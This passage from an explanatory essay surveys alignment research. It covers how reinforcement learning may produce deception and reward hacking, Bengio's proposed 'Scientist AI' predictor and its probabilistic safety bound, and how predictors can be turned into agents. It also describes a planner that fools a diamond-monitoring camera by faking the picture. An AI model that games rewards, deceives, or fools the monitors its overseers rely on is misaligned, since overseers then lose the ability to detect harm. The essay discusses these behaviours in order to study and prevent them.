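Marks and colleagues leave open whether heavier training could give a model goals that don't belong to any character. They note that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players without pretraining, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human-like character. But a language model already contains many characters that can pursue goals, and adapting one may be easier than building something new. They saw no sign that the character view became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect further growth to make other kinds of agency more likely to develop.

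OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues warn in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that reinforcement learning can introduce deception and reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way). They are studying whether rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations can also produce good behaviour elsewhere. Geodesic Research, the group behind the Tice experiments, suspects that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment.

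### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that predicts but is not trained on the consequences of its outputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without acting on them. Its training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the system.

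Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal safety case. Their system would first label where each claim came from. If a blog post says "the bridge is safe", the training data would record only that its author wrote those words. The predictor would have to estimate the probability of the separate statement that the bridge is safe. Measurements, proofs and computed results can enter the data as facts.

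This would help with the GPT-3.5 example. A user could ask how likely a proposed solution is to work, instead of asking which text usually follows an ambitious heading. For harder questions, a second component would generate intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor would evaluate each one. Before releasing an answer, ordinary program code would query the predictor for the risk of harm and withhold the answer if that risk was too high.

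The central result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of possible predictors with the same loss. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

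Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The result depends on both assumptions. C would be large if a hidden goal happened to accompany features that training favours for other reasons. The paper also gives requirements for labelling the data but no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

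Even if its assumptions hold, the safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that use the predictor. The last exclusion matters because a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program can use it to predict the result of each possible action, take the action with the best predicted result, and repeat. V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm in much this way, although it learned only to predict.

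Such a loop can cause harm even if every prediction is accurate. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a camera monitoring a diamond. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture can still show a diamond after the real one is gone. A planner that chooses actions by the pictures they are predicted to produce can't distinguish protecting the diamond from faking the picture.

Another objection is that a company that gave up reinforcement learning would probably fall behind. Customers pay for systems that write software and operate computers, and reinforcement learning has produced large gains in this kind of work. LawZero proposes using its predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. The guardrail would block any action it rated as harmful. This plan is more realistic because it doesn't require anyone to stop building agents. But the guardrail would have to predict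 the effects of an agent's actions about as well as the agent does, and LawZero is now researching agentic extensions itself.

### Do video and sound change the argument?

The basic argument applies to any fixed data. A recording of a falling cup can't change in response to a prediction, whether the model predicts the next token or, like Sora, removes noise. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly include models of images, sound and video, which they describe as predictors with wider cameras.

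Training on more video might make a model depend less on stories about AI, since much footage shows objects and ordinary activity. But the video would also include films about hostile robots and recordings of people manipulating one another. GPT-4o occasionally replies in the user's voice, which already looks like an audio version of the simulator problem, with the model continuing the wrong speaker.

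Video also gives users new ways to specify a situation, which can introduce new errors. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a clip contains small violations of physics, a model may treat it as part of an animated film and predict what would happen in the film. A planner that relied on those predictions could choose actions that would work in the film but fail in the real world.

Tice and colleagues used only text, so their results don't show whether an hour of film about a hostile robot has more or less effect than a written story. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different footage and compare how they behave before and after reinforcement learning. The studies described here did not do this, so we don't know whether their results carry over to models that learn from video and sound.
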